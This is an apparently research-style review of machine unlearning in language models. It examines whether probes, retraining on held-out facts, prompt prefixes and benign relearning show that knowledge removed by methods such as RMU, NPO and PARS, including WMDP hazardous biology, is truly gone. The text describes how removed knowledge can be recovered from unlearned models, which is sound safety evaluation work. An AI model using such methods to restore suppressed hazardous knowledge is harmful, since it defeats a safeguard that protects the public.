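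Their other test of RMU used the TOFU questions and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. The probes again recovered more than the outputs revealed for almost all the methods, but RMU had not hidden the answers very well. An automatic check of whether one sentence implies another found that 26.7% of the model's answers matched the facts before unlearning and 17.4% still did after RMU. On a measure of how much leaks when someone samples 64 answers to each question, the model's score rose from 84.3 before RMU to 96.7 after it. A probe's success is unsurprising when ordinary sampling still produces the answers. The biology experiment is the better test of hidden knowledge because RMU had brought Zephyr's multiple-choice accuracy close to guessing.

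### Why the results can differ

Both sets of results could be accurate, because the probes measure different things. Dingeto's probe and the letter probes can succeed only if the activations distinguish the right option from the wrong ones. Experts wrote the wrong options in WMDP, which are often close to the right one, as in a question about which of four mutations arises in a poliovirus grown in cell culture. A model could lose the ability to choose among such options but keep much related knowledge, which a probe that writes free text can express.

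A generative probe can also draw on more of the model than a letter probe, which makes one prediction from one activation. After the generative probe predicts a token, the unlearned model processes that token and computes new activations, from which the probe predicts the next token. If the probe gets the first word of a technical term right, the model's general language ability may be enough to complete the term.

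The scoring also differs. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, and a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. The judge grades answers from 1 to 4, so an answer can earn partial credit for naming a plausible technique or the right family of viruses. RMU left most of Zephyr's knowledge of college biology in place, so the model might write such answers without knowing the specific fact. We can't tell how much of the reported leakage this explains without knowing what a model ignorant of the hazardous material would score.

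The probes also differ greatly in size. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 entries in each activation and 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a full output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 131 million weights, while a four-way linear probe has 4 × 4,096 ≈ 16,000. But Hewitt and Liang's results showed that the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise, and even the small probe has far more weights than training questions. It matters more whether anything learned from the training answers helps with the test answers. It probably does, since the questions cover only six topics and the names of the same viruses and laboratory techniques are likely to recur. After 1,000 training answers, an output layer could have learned which terms tend to answer questions of this kind.

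Retraining the output layer also adds information during the evaluation. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning introduce substantial new information into the model. Reisizadeh and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add the new information to the probe, but their score can still reflect what the test added rather than what the model retained.

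Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report running their probe on a model that never had the knowledge, in either the main text or the appendices. Such a control would resolve much of the uncertainty about their result. Retraining a reference model without hazardous biology is impractical, but it would be easier to train the same probe on a model too weak to answer the questions, or to use a control task with swapped answers. If the probe scored about as well there, the recovery from RMU would mostly reflect the probe's own training. Until someone runs such a control, the experiment suggests that RMU leaves hazardous content in the activations but is weak evidence about how much.

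### A small experiment with a model that was never taught

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) reports a control of this kind, using linear probes and invented facts. Kaleem made up 156 people and taught Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, the birth cities of 108 of them, drawn from a set of 12. Kaleem then used RMU to try to remove 48 of these facts and, for comparison, retrained a reference model on everything except those 48 people.

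The probes predicted a person's city from the activation at the end of a prompt, and each probe was tested only on people who did not appear in its training prompts. After RMU, the probes were right 10% of the time, the same as on the reference model, while guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

Kaleem also checked that the probes could have found the facts if they had been there. In further copies of the model, Kaleem froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones to suppress the answers, so the lower activations were identical to the original's. These copies' answers showed no more knowledge of the facts than the reference model's, but probes at the last layer distinguished the copies from the reference model with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The same comparison gave 0.50 for RMU. This supports the conclusion from the earlier negative results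 that RMU leaves little for a linear probe to find above the edited layers.

The logit lens did find a trace of the right city in the RMU model. Kaleem recorded the highest log-probability that any middle layer gave to that city, and on this measure the RMU model was 59% of the way from the reference model to the original. But Kaleem's version of RMU also changed only three layers, just below the one where it applied the forget loss, so activations before those layers are the same as in the original model. If the middle layers include any of these earlier layers, part of the trace was bound to survive.

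The RMU model's outputs also showed signs of the removed facts. It gave the correct city a log-probability about 8 units lower than the reference model did, which makes the city roughly 3,000 times less likely. A model never trained on data about a person has no information with which to single out that person's true birthplace for a low probability. However, the RMU model might give every city a low probability when the prompt contains one of the forgotten names. In that case, the low probability would reveal which people were targeted for unlearning but not where they were born.

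The experiment is much easier to interpret than the tests on WMDP, but its results may not carry over to WMDP. Each fact was a single word that the model had learned only hours or days earlier, in three passes through a small dataset. RMU was also hard to apply. It never made GPT-2 forget without excessive damage, and on Qwen3 it met Kaleem's limits only after Kaleem raised the number of training steps from 600 to 1,500. Kaleem did not train a generative probe, so we still don't know what one would score on a model that was never taught the facts.

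### Could a shared offset hide the answers?

Probes might also miss an answer because RMU pushes all hazardous activations towards the same vector. Gandikota and colleagues found that the activations' abnormal lengths persist through all later layers. The activations may therefore consist of a large shared offset plus small differences that still depend on the answer. This explanation is an inference, since none of the probing experiments above was designed to test it.

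The offset can distort logit lens results most easily. Suppose it adds 3 to the score for "A", 1 to the score for "B" and nothing to "C" and "D", while the right answer to each question gets an extra 0.5. "A" then scores highest on every question, and accuracy is about 25%. But if a researcher subtracts each letter's average score over all the questions, the right letter scores highest every time. A trained linear probe normally includes a constant for each letter, which makes this correction automatically, so it is harder to attribute the failure of Li and colleagues' probes to the offset.

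Dingeto's probe is also unaffected by an offset that is the same for all of a question's options. The offset cancels when the method subtracts the wrong options from the right one. When the probe scores a new question, the offset adds the same amount to every option's score, so their ranking doesn't change.

The probe can fail if the push varies between options, for example because one option names a dangerous virus and another does not. Suppose each activation has two entries. The first is the strength of the push, which varies with a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to which option is right. The second is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The recognition direction should give the first entry no weight, but with 100 known questions, that entry will typically get a weight of about 1.2, positive or negative, by chance. It then adds noise of about 12 to each option's score,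 while being right adds only 1. The probe therefore does barely better than guessing, although the second entry identifies the right option perfectly.

Standardising would solve the problem in this example. If the researcher first divides each entry by its standard deviation, the right option leads by about 5, and the noise falls to about 0.1. Dingeto found that this step raised the recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735 on Gemma-3, where a few entries of the activation are extremely large. That model had not undergone unlearning. The stricter analysis of RMU on gemma-2-9b used unstandardised activations, so the low score there may have the same cause.

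The comparison with Gemma-3 is weaker than it seems, however. Standardising helped there because the disturbance was concentrated in a few entries. Li and colleagues draw every entry of the target vector from the same range, between 0 and 1, so RMU spreads its offset over all the entries. Dividing each entry by its own standard deviation would shrink them all by similar amounts and leave the offset about as dominant as before. A better check would be to remove the offset's direction, or to whiten the activations as LEACE does, and then refit the probe. Dingeto's positive control for the RMU analysis scored 0.751, so the probe was working in general, but a control on activations without RMU's offset could not rule out this failure.

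Such a correction could also recover only limited information, because RMU's forget loss penalises all differences between activations on hazardous text. Training therefore shrinks the informative differences as well as adding the offset. If those differences have shrunk to nothing, removing the offset will not restore them.

RMU does not seem to have removed all the relevant information from Zephyr-7B's activations. Łucki and colleagues estimated the direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations at each layer, then removed that direction while the RMU model was running. This restored most of the lost biology score. It could have worked even if the activations did not contain the answers. If they still identified the question, the later layers, whose weights RMU had not changed, could have supplied the answer.

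## Whether a failed probe shows that knowledge is gone

A probe reads the activations a model computes for each input, but the facts the model has learned are stored in its weights. An edit can stop the model from retrieving a fact without changing the weights that store it. Every probe for that fact then fails, even though reversing the edit would make the fact retrievable again.

A network can still store answers in its weights when no probe can decode them from its activations. Suppose an early layer represents one question as (g, 0) and another as (0, g), with g = 1. A later layer stores the answers as two weights, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". It multiplies the first entry by +1 and the second by −1, then adds the results, so it outputs +1 for the first question and −1 for the second. To make the network forget, a developer sets g to 0. Both questions now produce (0, 0) and identical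 activations in all later layers, so no probe, even a nonlinear one, can tell the answers apart. But the two weights are unchanged, and setting g back to 1 restores both answers.

RMU may work much like this. It edits only three layers. Li and colleagues' probes scored near chance, but they test activations, so they could not have detected a fact that the unedited layers store but no longer retrieve. Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score also tests activations and has the same limitation.

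### Which parts of the model unlearning changes

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues looked for the change inside the network. They treat the MLP in each layer as a memory whose output is a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

The value vectors v₁, v₂, … are fixed weights that store facts. The coefficients m₁, m₂, … depend on the input x and determine which facts the layer retrieves. In the two-question network, the stored +1 and −1 correspond to the value vectors, and setting g to 0 makes both coefficients zero.

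Hong and colleagues used DPO or gradient difference (GradDiff) to unlearn ten well-known concepts from each of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo. They then restored one component at a time to its original state and measured how far the token scores returned to the original model's, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

| What they restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
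| Value vectors, in any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| Coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring the original value vectors recovered nothing, but this result is ambiguous by itself because value vectors can't contribute while their coefficients are wrong. Restoring the original coefficients was more informative. The unlearned model's value vectors then produced nearly the original output, so unlearning had left them almost intact.

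This doesn't show that the unlearned model could still answer by itself, because the restored coefficients came from the original model, which had already computed what to retrieve, and may have supplied much of the answer. The experiment also didn't include RMU. A more direct test would check whether the unlearned model, without help from the original, can still produce facts it hasn't been retrained on.

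### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They first define what it would mean for the weights to hold no information about a fact. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the training data would have said so, and training would have produced different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would not be predictably different. With θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer, the condition is

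I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This definition avoids the problem that a question's text already determines its answer. It lets the answer vary between possible worlds while the question stays the same, so the mutual information measures what the weights contribute. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others, and split it at random into T and V. The developer unlearns both parts. An attacker then gets the unlearned model and the facts in T, retrains the model on T and tests it on V. The developer's aim is to find the method U that achieves

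min over U of max over attacks of (expected accuracy on V)

Retraining on T is only one possible attack, so the weights contain at least as much knowledge as it recovers and possibly more, much as activations can contain more than a probe decodes.

The facts in V can't come from the retraining data, because T doesn't contain them and the facts are independent. In the two-question network, retraining g on the first question alone returns it to 1, which also restores the second answer. If the developer had left g at 1 and erased the two stored weights, retraining on the first question would restore only the first answer. The test can therefore distinguish blocked retrieval from erasure, at least when the same change blocks many facts.

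Other researchers had measured how quickly a model relearns what it forgot. Deeb and Roger object that these measurements lack a reliable baseline, because nobody knows how few training steps relearning must take to be evidence that the knowledge was still there. Testing on V needs no such baseline, provided the facts are independent.

### Recovery of pretrained and fine-tuned facts

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B. They tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, and considered only settings that lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They unlearned the facts as ordinary sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. Each dataset had 628 questions in T and 157 in V, and they averaged the results of two runs with different splits, with a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points.

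Their measure of success is

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

| Facts | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | Above 88% for every method |
| General knowledge from MMLU | Pretraining | Above 88% for every method |
| A filtered set of WMDP questions | Pretraining | Above 88% for every method |
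| Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two |

The recovery rate overstates recovery somewhat, because a model that only guesses doesn't score zero. If the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one scores 57.2% after retraining, the recovery rate is 88%, but the model has regained only about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. Training on wrong answers also lowered accuracy less than the other methods did, so there was less to recover. Neither point changes the conclusion much, since accuracy on the pretrained facts came close to its original level. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the years.

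The invented birth years provide the best check on independence. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of them and retrained it on the facts in T. Their best result was 31.2% accuracy on V, compared with 25% for guessing, and some of that difference may be luck because it comes from the best result. The retraining therefore taught the model little or nothing about V.

They had no such control for the pretrained facts, because every available model has already learned them, so independence depends on how they built the datasets. For WMDP, they removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill instead of a fact, which left 785 of 3,260 questions. A model may still be able to infer some answers from knowledge that the developer never targeted. For example, one question is when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. He succeeded Franco within days of Franco's death in November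 1975, so a model that remembers the death can work out the answer. If the model recovered such an answer, that would show that it can still arrive at the fact, but not that the original record of the fact survived.

The low recovery of the birth years after two of the methods has two possible explanations. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, so the methods may have removed those facts. Alternatively, the methods may have blocked each fact separately, so that unblocking one did not restore the rest. Either way, a test on facts added by fine-tuning can make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be on pretrained knowledge. This matters for TOFU, where a model learns about fictitious authors by fine-tuning.

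The result also depended on whether the invented names were unique. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the facts. When Deeb and Roger used unique names, most of that recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers.

### Models on which probes had failed

After RMU, the recovery rate was high even for the invented birth years. The facts in Kaleem's study were also invented and added by fine-tuning, so they could still have been in the weights even though linear probes decoded no more from the RMU model than from a reference model that had never learned them.

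Deeb and Roger also tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and retraining recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on their filtered WMDP questions. Łucki and colleagues found that this model scored near chance when they read its layers. After light changes that taught it no hazardous content, its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions returned to about 62%, compared with 64.4% originally. A probe can therefore fail on this model while the weights still hold nearly everything the benchmark measures.

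In that comparison, the logit lens decoded less from the RMU model than from the models treated with NPO or refusal training, but the RMU model regained the most accuracy. Three treatments of one model are too few to establish that less decodable knowledge is easier to recover, but they show that ranking methods by how poorly probes perform can put the least robust method first.

### Why retraining on some facts brings back others

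*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that unlearning installs one mechanism, like the single number g, that suppresses the whole forget set. Retraining on any part of the set disables the mechanism for the rest too.

Their method, layered unlearning, is meant to create several mechanisms instead. With two groups of facts, A and B, the developer first unlearns A while training the model to retain B, and then unlearns both. If this leaves a mechanism that affects only A, retraining on B shouldn't disable it. They tried this on two toy problems. In one, a classifier separates clusters of points in a plane from their background. In the other, a one-layer language model predicts the next of three tokens. The table gives accuracy on A, with retraining on B only.

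| Problem | Original | After ordinary unlearning | After retraining on B | After layered unlearning and retraining on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of points | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Next token | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

The drop in the last column supports the idea of a shared mechanism. However, the toy problems don't meet Deeb and Roger's condition of independence. In the token problem, the same token usually follows both "a" and "b", so a model retrained on what follows "b" might predict the same token after "a" even if it had never learned to do so before. In the cluster problem, recovery was weaker when Qian and colleagues kept the groups further apart, which suggests that some of the recovery was ordinary generalisation.

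They also applied layered unlearning to Zephyr-7B with RMU. Retraining on a later group of facts then recovered less of the earlier groups, but retraining on the earliest group still recovered much of the rest. The protection therefore depends on which facts an attacker has.

Models can also recover forgotten material after training on data that contains none of it, which researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Ideally, the retrained model should not recover the material from the same benign data. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), Siddiqui and colleagues made this comparison for image classifiers in 2025 and found that training on retained data alone restored accuracy on the forgotten data after most unlearning methods, but not in the retrained model. That difference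 is good evidence that the unlearned networks' weights still held something that the retrained model's didn't.

### Training a model against its probes

If decodable activations made relearning easier, lowering decodability should make it harder. Reisizadeh and colleagues tried this with PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), which trains a model to defeat generative probes. The model minimises

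L_forget + α·L_retain − (β/n)·L_probe

L_forget is the NPO loss, and L_retain preserves performance on the retain set. L_probe is the total loss of n probes, each attached to a different layer and trained to predict the forgotten text from the current activations. L_probe is subtracted, so the model is trained to make these probes fail even after they have been optimised. On Llama-2-7B, Reisizadeh and colleagues attached probes to four of the last eight layers.

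They then retrained each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten text. The table gives results on MUSE-News, the benchmark built on BBC news. Knowledge recall measures how many of the right keywords appear in the model's answers, and verbatim recall measures how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, and SURE comes from research on how compressing a model can undo unlearning.

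| Method | Knowledge, before retraining | Knowledge, after | Verbatim, before retraining | Verbatim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | – | 56.3 | – |
| GradDiff | 53.4 | 57.1 | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 47.1 | 52.7 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 41.3 | 50.1 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 42.3 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| SURE | 38.7 | 49.5 | 0.0 | 39.5 |
| PARS | 40.1 | 45.3 | 0.9 | 26.8 |

PARS reduced relearning but did not prevent it. Compared with SAM, knowledge recall after retraining was about 10% lower and verbatim recall about 35% lower. (Reisizadeh and colleagues give these reductions as 19% and 61%, which don't match their own table.)

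The lower scores may not mean that the weights hold less knowledge. After retraining, GradDiff and SimNPO had higher verbatim recall than the original model, so the retraining must have taught them some of the text. Unlike Deeb and Roger's test, this one doesn't distinguish facts the model recovers from facts it relearns. PARS may have left less to recover, or it may have made the model slower to learn. A reference model given the same 75 steps would help decide between these explanations, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report one.

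The benefit also disappeared on TOFU. PARS began with a lower score than NPO for answers that matched the facts (13.0 against 18.6), but both scored 20.4 after retraining. PARS also seems to leave a trace of its own. On a measure of how familiar the forgotten text is to the model, the original scored −1.8, the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, but a score so far from the others probably means that the model assigns the text an abnormally low probability. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could use that to identify what the developer tried to remove.

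Reisizadeh and colleagues probed PARS only with the kind of generative probe it trains against. They didn't try linear classifiers, recognition probes or activation patching. This is a serious gap, because in concept erasure, newly trained classifiers could often still decode the concept after adversarial training. Reisizadeh and colleagues also didn't test PARS on WMDP.

A PARS model could still store the facts even if every type of probe failed on it. The probe term depends only on activations, so blocking retrieval can satisfy it, as happens in the two-question network when g is 0. Training against probes could also change the stored facts, but the objective doesn't require this.

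### Hosted models and open-weight models

People who trust a failed probe can reply that its result applies to the model as deployed. An attacker who retrains that model makes a different one, which the developer never claimed would lack the knowledge. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for RMU. They exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from the threats they consider, because a company that keeps its model's weights private can always apply unlearning just before it serves the model. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model through its service, it can apply unlearning again afterwards.

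Some evidence suggests that unlearned knowledge is harder to recover when the weights are fixed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports several failed attempts to recover knowledge from a version of Yi-6B unlearned by gradient ascent. These included rewording the questions, adding a jailbreak prompt and giving five examples from the forget set. Compressing the weights to four bits, which changes them only slightly, also failed. On this account, the knowledge would return only after larger changes to the weights, which users of a hosted model can't make.

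But a probe covers only the inputs it was tested on, and a different prompt produces different activations. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering some supposedly unlearned knowledge by changing only the prompt, about twice as much as by repeatedly sampling answers to the original prompt. Łucki and colleagues' prompt prefixes also recovered knowledge from the RMU model without changing its weights. In the two-question network, the equivalent would be a prompt that makes g nonzero again.

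The reply therefore holds for a hosted model under two conditions. The tests must include prompts written to defeat the unlearning, and either users can't change the weights or the company unlearns and tests again after they do. The model's outputs are then the main evidence, and a failed probe adds some assurance that a middle layer isn't computing an answer that a slightly different prompt could bring out. A failed linear probe adds less, since the model's later layers can decode more than a linear probe can.

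The reply fails for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights and retrain them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address relearning in such models, although they expect it to limit misuse by people who run them unmodified. A developer who plans to release weights would learn more from retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on the rest. Passing that test wouldn't prove that the facts are gone, since Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts that a method has blocked one by one in different parts of the network. To check that the test can find facts known to be present, they taught a model invented birth years using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed the answers using only the second half, which lowered accuracy to 35%. Retraining on some of the birth years raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

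## Whether a successful probe shows that knowledge was kept

A probe that answers new questions about a removed subject may be decoding knowledge that the model kept, but it could also succeed in three other ways. It may have learned the content from its own training questions. It may be using related knowledge that the developer meant to keep, such as general biology. Or the answers may be easy to guess from the options alone.

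### Questions that give away their answers

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Without seeing the question, a language model can pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or guess that the question is about recycling.

Many WMDP questions have similar flaws. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put the first figure at 46%, perhaps because they measured length differently. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and all three chose the correct option on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions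 (32%). Random guessing would have made all three correct on only 25%, even if they had always made the same guess.

Some of the 405 questions still require knowledge of biology, since a model might recognise that one option is true and the others false. Some of the remaining 868 also contain clues, because a question stays in the set if even one of the three models missed it.

A linear probe trained on half of the WMDP questions could therefore score well above 25% by learning to select long options, if the activations encode their length. The letter probes on the RMU model scored close to 25%, so they didn't learn even this pattern. The generative probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues don't have this problem, because their input doesn't include the options.

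O'Brien and colleagues found signs that this kind of guessing matters in practice. They trained models from scratch on data without hazardous biology, then searched for a change to the activations that made the models answer 32 practice questions correctly. The change also raised their scores on other multiple-choice questions, but not when each answer was scored separately, without the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. A probe trained on such questions could learn the same tricks.

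Guessing may also inflate the scores of attacks on unlearned models. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy, and for 14% of the other seven. This suggests that some of the gain came from guessing the longest option, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

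### Features that correlate with the removed concept

A probe can also use information that is correlated with the removed concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the probe doesn't need that information. In the paper's set-up, an activation has two separate parts. One depends on the concept, such as a person's gender, and the other on the network's task, such as identifying the person's profession. A linear probe can separate men from women perfectly using the gender part alone.

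A maximum-margin probe maximises the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. On data that a linear probe can separate, ordinary training with cross-entropy approaches this solution if it runs for long enough. If a probe uses only the gender part of the representation, and the profession part also separates men from women among the examples nearest to that probe's boundary, then the maximum-margin probe will give the profession part some weight.

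For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, the first for gender and the second for profession. Women have activations (1, 1) or (3, −1), and men have (−1, −1) or (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number is always right, and the nearest activations are 1 away from its decision boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers is also always right, but the nearest activations are √2 (about 1.41) away. The maximum-margin probe therefore weights both numbers equally, although the profession number has the wrong sign for half of the activations.

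If an engineer then deletes the first number, a new probe can still predict gender from the second. If 80% of people have the activation (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the probe is right 80% of the time, even though nothing that depends directly on gender is left.

Kumar and colleagues saw something similar in a network trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They used adversarial training to remove information about negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are common in contradictions. The accuracy of a probe for negation levelled off above 50%, in line with how often the negation and contradiction labels agreed. This would happen if the activations encoded only whether the sentences contradict each other, but it could also happen if information about negation remained, and the probe's accuracy couldn't distinguish the two cases. A separate test showed that the network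 still relied on negation to some extent.

Their main experiment tested INLP, which uses linear probes to choose the directions it deletes. They first trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers couldn't have learned to use it. Removing the concept should have left their accuracy unchanged. Instead, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to chance accuracy whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. The accuracy of two tweet classifiers fell below 60%. In amnesic probing, these drops would count as evidence that the classifiers used the concept.

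The theorem shows only that the probe gives the correlated part some weight, which may be small. The experiments are better evidence that the effect can be large, at least over many rounds of INLP. In unlearning, developers often want to keep correlated knowledge. For example, the college biology that remained in Zephyr-7B after RMU may help a probe rule out wrong answers about viruses.

### Why the retrained model is the right baseline

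Comparison with a retrained reference model controls for all three alternative explanations. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on the reference model, using the same questions. The new probe can learn as much from its training questions, draw on the same related knowledge and exploit the same clues in the options. Its score therefore estimates what a probe can achieve without the removed knowledge.

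Suppose that a probe scores 80% on the original model, 60% on the unlearned model and 55% on the retrained model, and that guessing scores 25%. Measured from chance, the unlearned model has kept 35 of the original's 55 points, or 64%. Measured from the retrained model, the calculation is

share kept = (unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained) = (60 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 20%

The first figure suggests that unlearning mostly failed, and the second that it mostly worked. The second is the better estimate of what the model kept, because a probe can score 30 of the 55 points on a model that never saw the forget set. The five-point difference between the two probes may also be noise, since its standard error with 200 test questions is about five points if the probes' errors are independent.

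The retrained model can score well above chance. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained on TOFU without the forget set still answered many questions about the forgotten authors correctly, including some that seem hard to infer. This is probably because the forgotten examples resemble the retained ones.

Training involves randomness, though, so one retrained model is only a sample. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small language models, then repeated the retraining several times. They measured how well a model knew each fact. For nine facts in ten, this measure varied by up to 0.93 natural-log units between repetitions, and by more in some model families. A gap from the retrained model that is smaller than this kind of variation isn't evidence that a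 model kept anything.

Yang and Yeung also found that the comparison with a retrained model has to use new wording. Some unlearned models matched the retrained model on the phrasings used in training but gave the forgotten facts a much higher probability when the wording changed. A probe tested only on the original phrasings could miss the same knowledge.

### Linear probes on seven unlearned image classifiers

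Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared probes on original, retrained and unlearned networks. They used seven methods to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then froze each network and trained a new linear output layer on images from all ten classes, including the forgotten one. The last two columns of the table show the results of the calculation from the previous example, with chance at 10%.

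| Network | Output, forgotten class (%) | Probe, forgotten class (%) | Probe, other classes (%) | Share kept, from chance (%) | Share kept, from retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 | 98.11 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 45.14 | 98.26 | 40 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 46.02 | 98.08 | 41 | 2 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 49.38 | 85.19 | 45 | 8 |
| UNSIR | 0.00 | 54.18 | 23.91 | 50 | 17 |
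| SSD | 0.00 | 70.24 | 97.37 | 68 | 47 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 70.24 | 96.50 | 68 | 47 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 74.68 | 97.45 | 73 | 56 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 83.38 | 98.10 | 83 | 72 |

The probe recognises 45% of the forgotten images even on the network retrained without that class. With SCRUB, its accuracy is within a percentage point of that baseline, while with four other methods it is at least 25 points higher. UNSIR is also fairly close to the baseline, but it damages the network so badly that the probe recognises only 24% of the images from the other classes.

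In Gao and colleagues' similar test, the retrained network's baseline score was 77%. The two groups trained their networks and probes differently, so a baseline from one experiment isn't valid for the other. Gao and colleagues' probe scores after SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD were all below 77%, so they are not evidence that the networks kept anything. Random-label and SalUn still clearly failed.

SCRUB seems to have passed the probe test, but Yong and colleagues found that it left the network with activations unlike a retrained network's. They compared networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar, with 1 meaning a complete match. On forgotten images, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.78 and 0.84. After SCRUB, the average similarity to the retrained networks was 0.52, lower than the original network's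 0.58. SCRUB was also less effective at forgetting in larger tests. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 still classified 68% of the forgotten images correctly after SCRUB.

Yong and colleagues therefore call linear probing a useful check but "not a complete account of retraining consistency". This is a fair warning, but a low CKA doesn't show that a network kept the class either, because the unlearning method may have changed the activations in ways unrelated to the forgotten images.

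Their relearning test also gave different results from the probe. They fine-tuned networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted how many passes through these images it took to reach 90% accuracy on that class. SCRUB took 4 or 5 passes, while the retrained networks that reached 90% took 44 to 48. But SCRUB's accuracy on the other classes was then 0%, so it had probably started to assign almost every image to the forgotten class. Amnesiac never reached 90% in three runs, although its probe accuracy was almost 30 points above the baseline. SSD is more convincing evidence that information was kept, since it recovered in 25 to 35 passes and still classified about 80% of the images from other classes correctly.

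### A probe that never sees the deleted content

The probes on image classifiers were trained on labelled images of the forgotten class. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a probe only on material the model is supposed to keep.

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar with 24 symbols at each level. Each symbol has six rules, and each rule replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below. Four rounds of replacement turn one symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences from this grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. The other three were the deleted rules.

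The probe predicts which symbol a section of the sequence came from, which guessing gets right about 4% of the time. Luo and colleagues trained it on sequences that used only kept rules, then tested it on sections that began with a deleted rule. The grammar assigns pairs to symbols at random, so the probe can't infer a deleted rule from the kept ones. It can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted pair much like the kept pairs for that symbol.

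During fine-tuning, the share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from half to almost zero. The probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% and declined only after far more training, in some cases thousands of times more steps. The model also kept using the deleted rules to interpret its input. When these rules appeared earlier in a sequence, the model could still predict the last token almost as well as possible. It lost this ability at about the time the probe's accuracy fell.

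The probe's later decline makes its early success more convincing. The surrounding tokens give some clue to the missing symbol, but that clue stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the probe worked early on and failed later.

Luo and colleagues think that training pushes the deleted rules out of the output in the first stage, and that accumulated noise destroys their representation in the second. Their optimiser makes steps of roughly constant size, proportional to the learning rate η. A consistent push moves a weight by about ηt in t steps, but random fluctuations partly cancel and move it by only about η√t. In the experiments, suppressing the rules took time proportional to 1/η and losing their representation took time proportional to 1/η², which fits this explanation.

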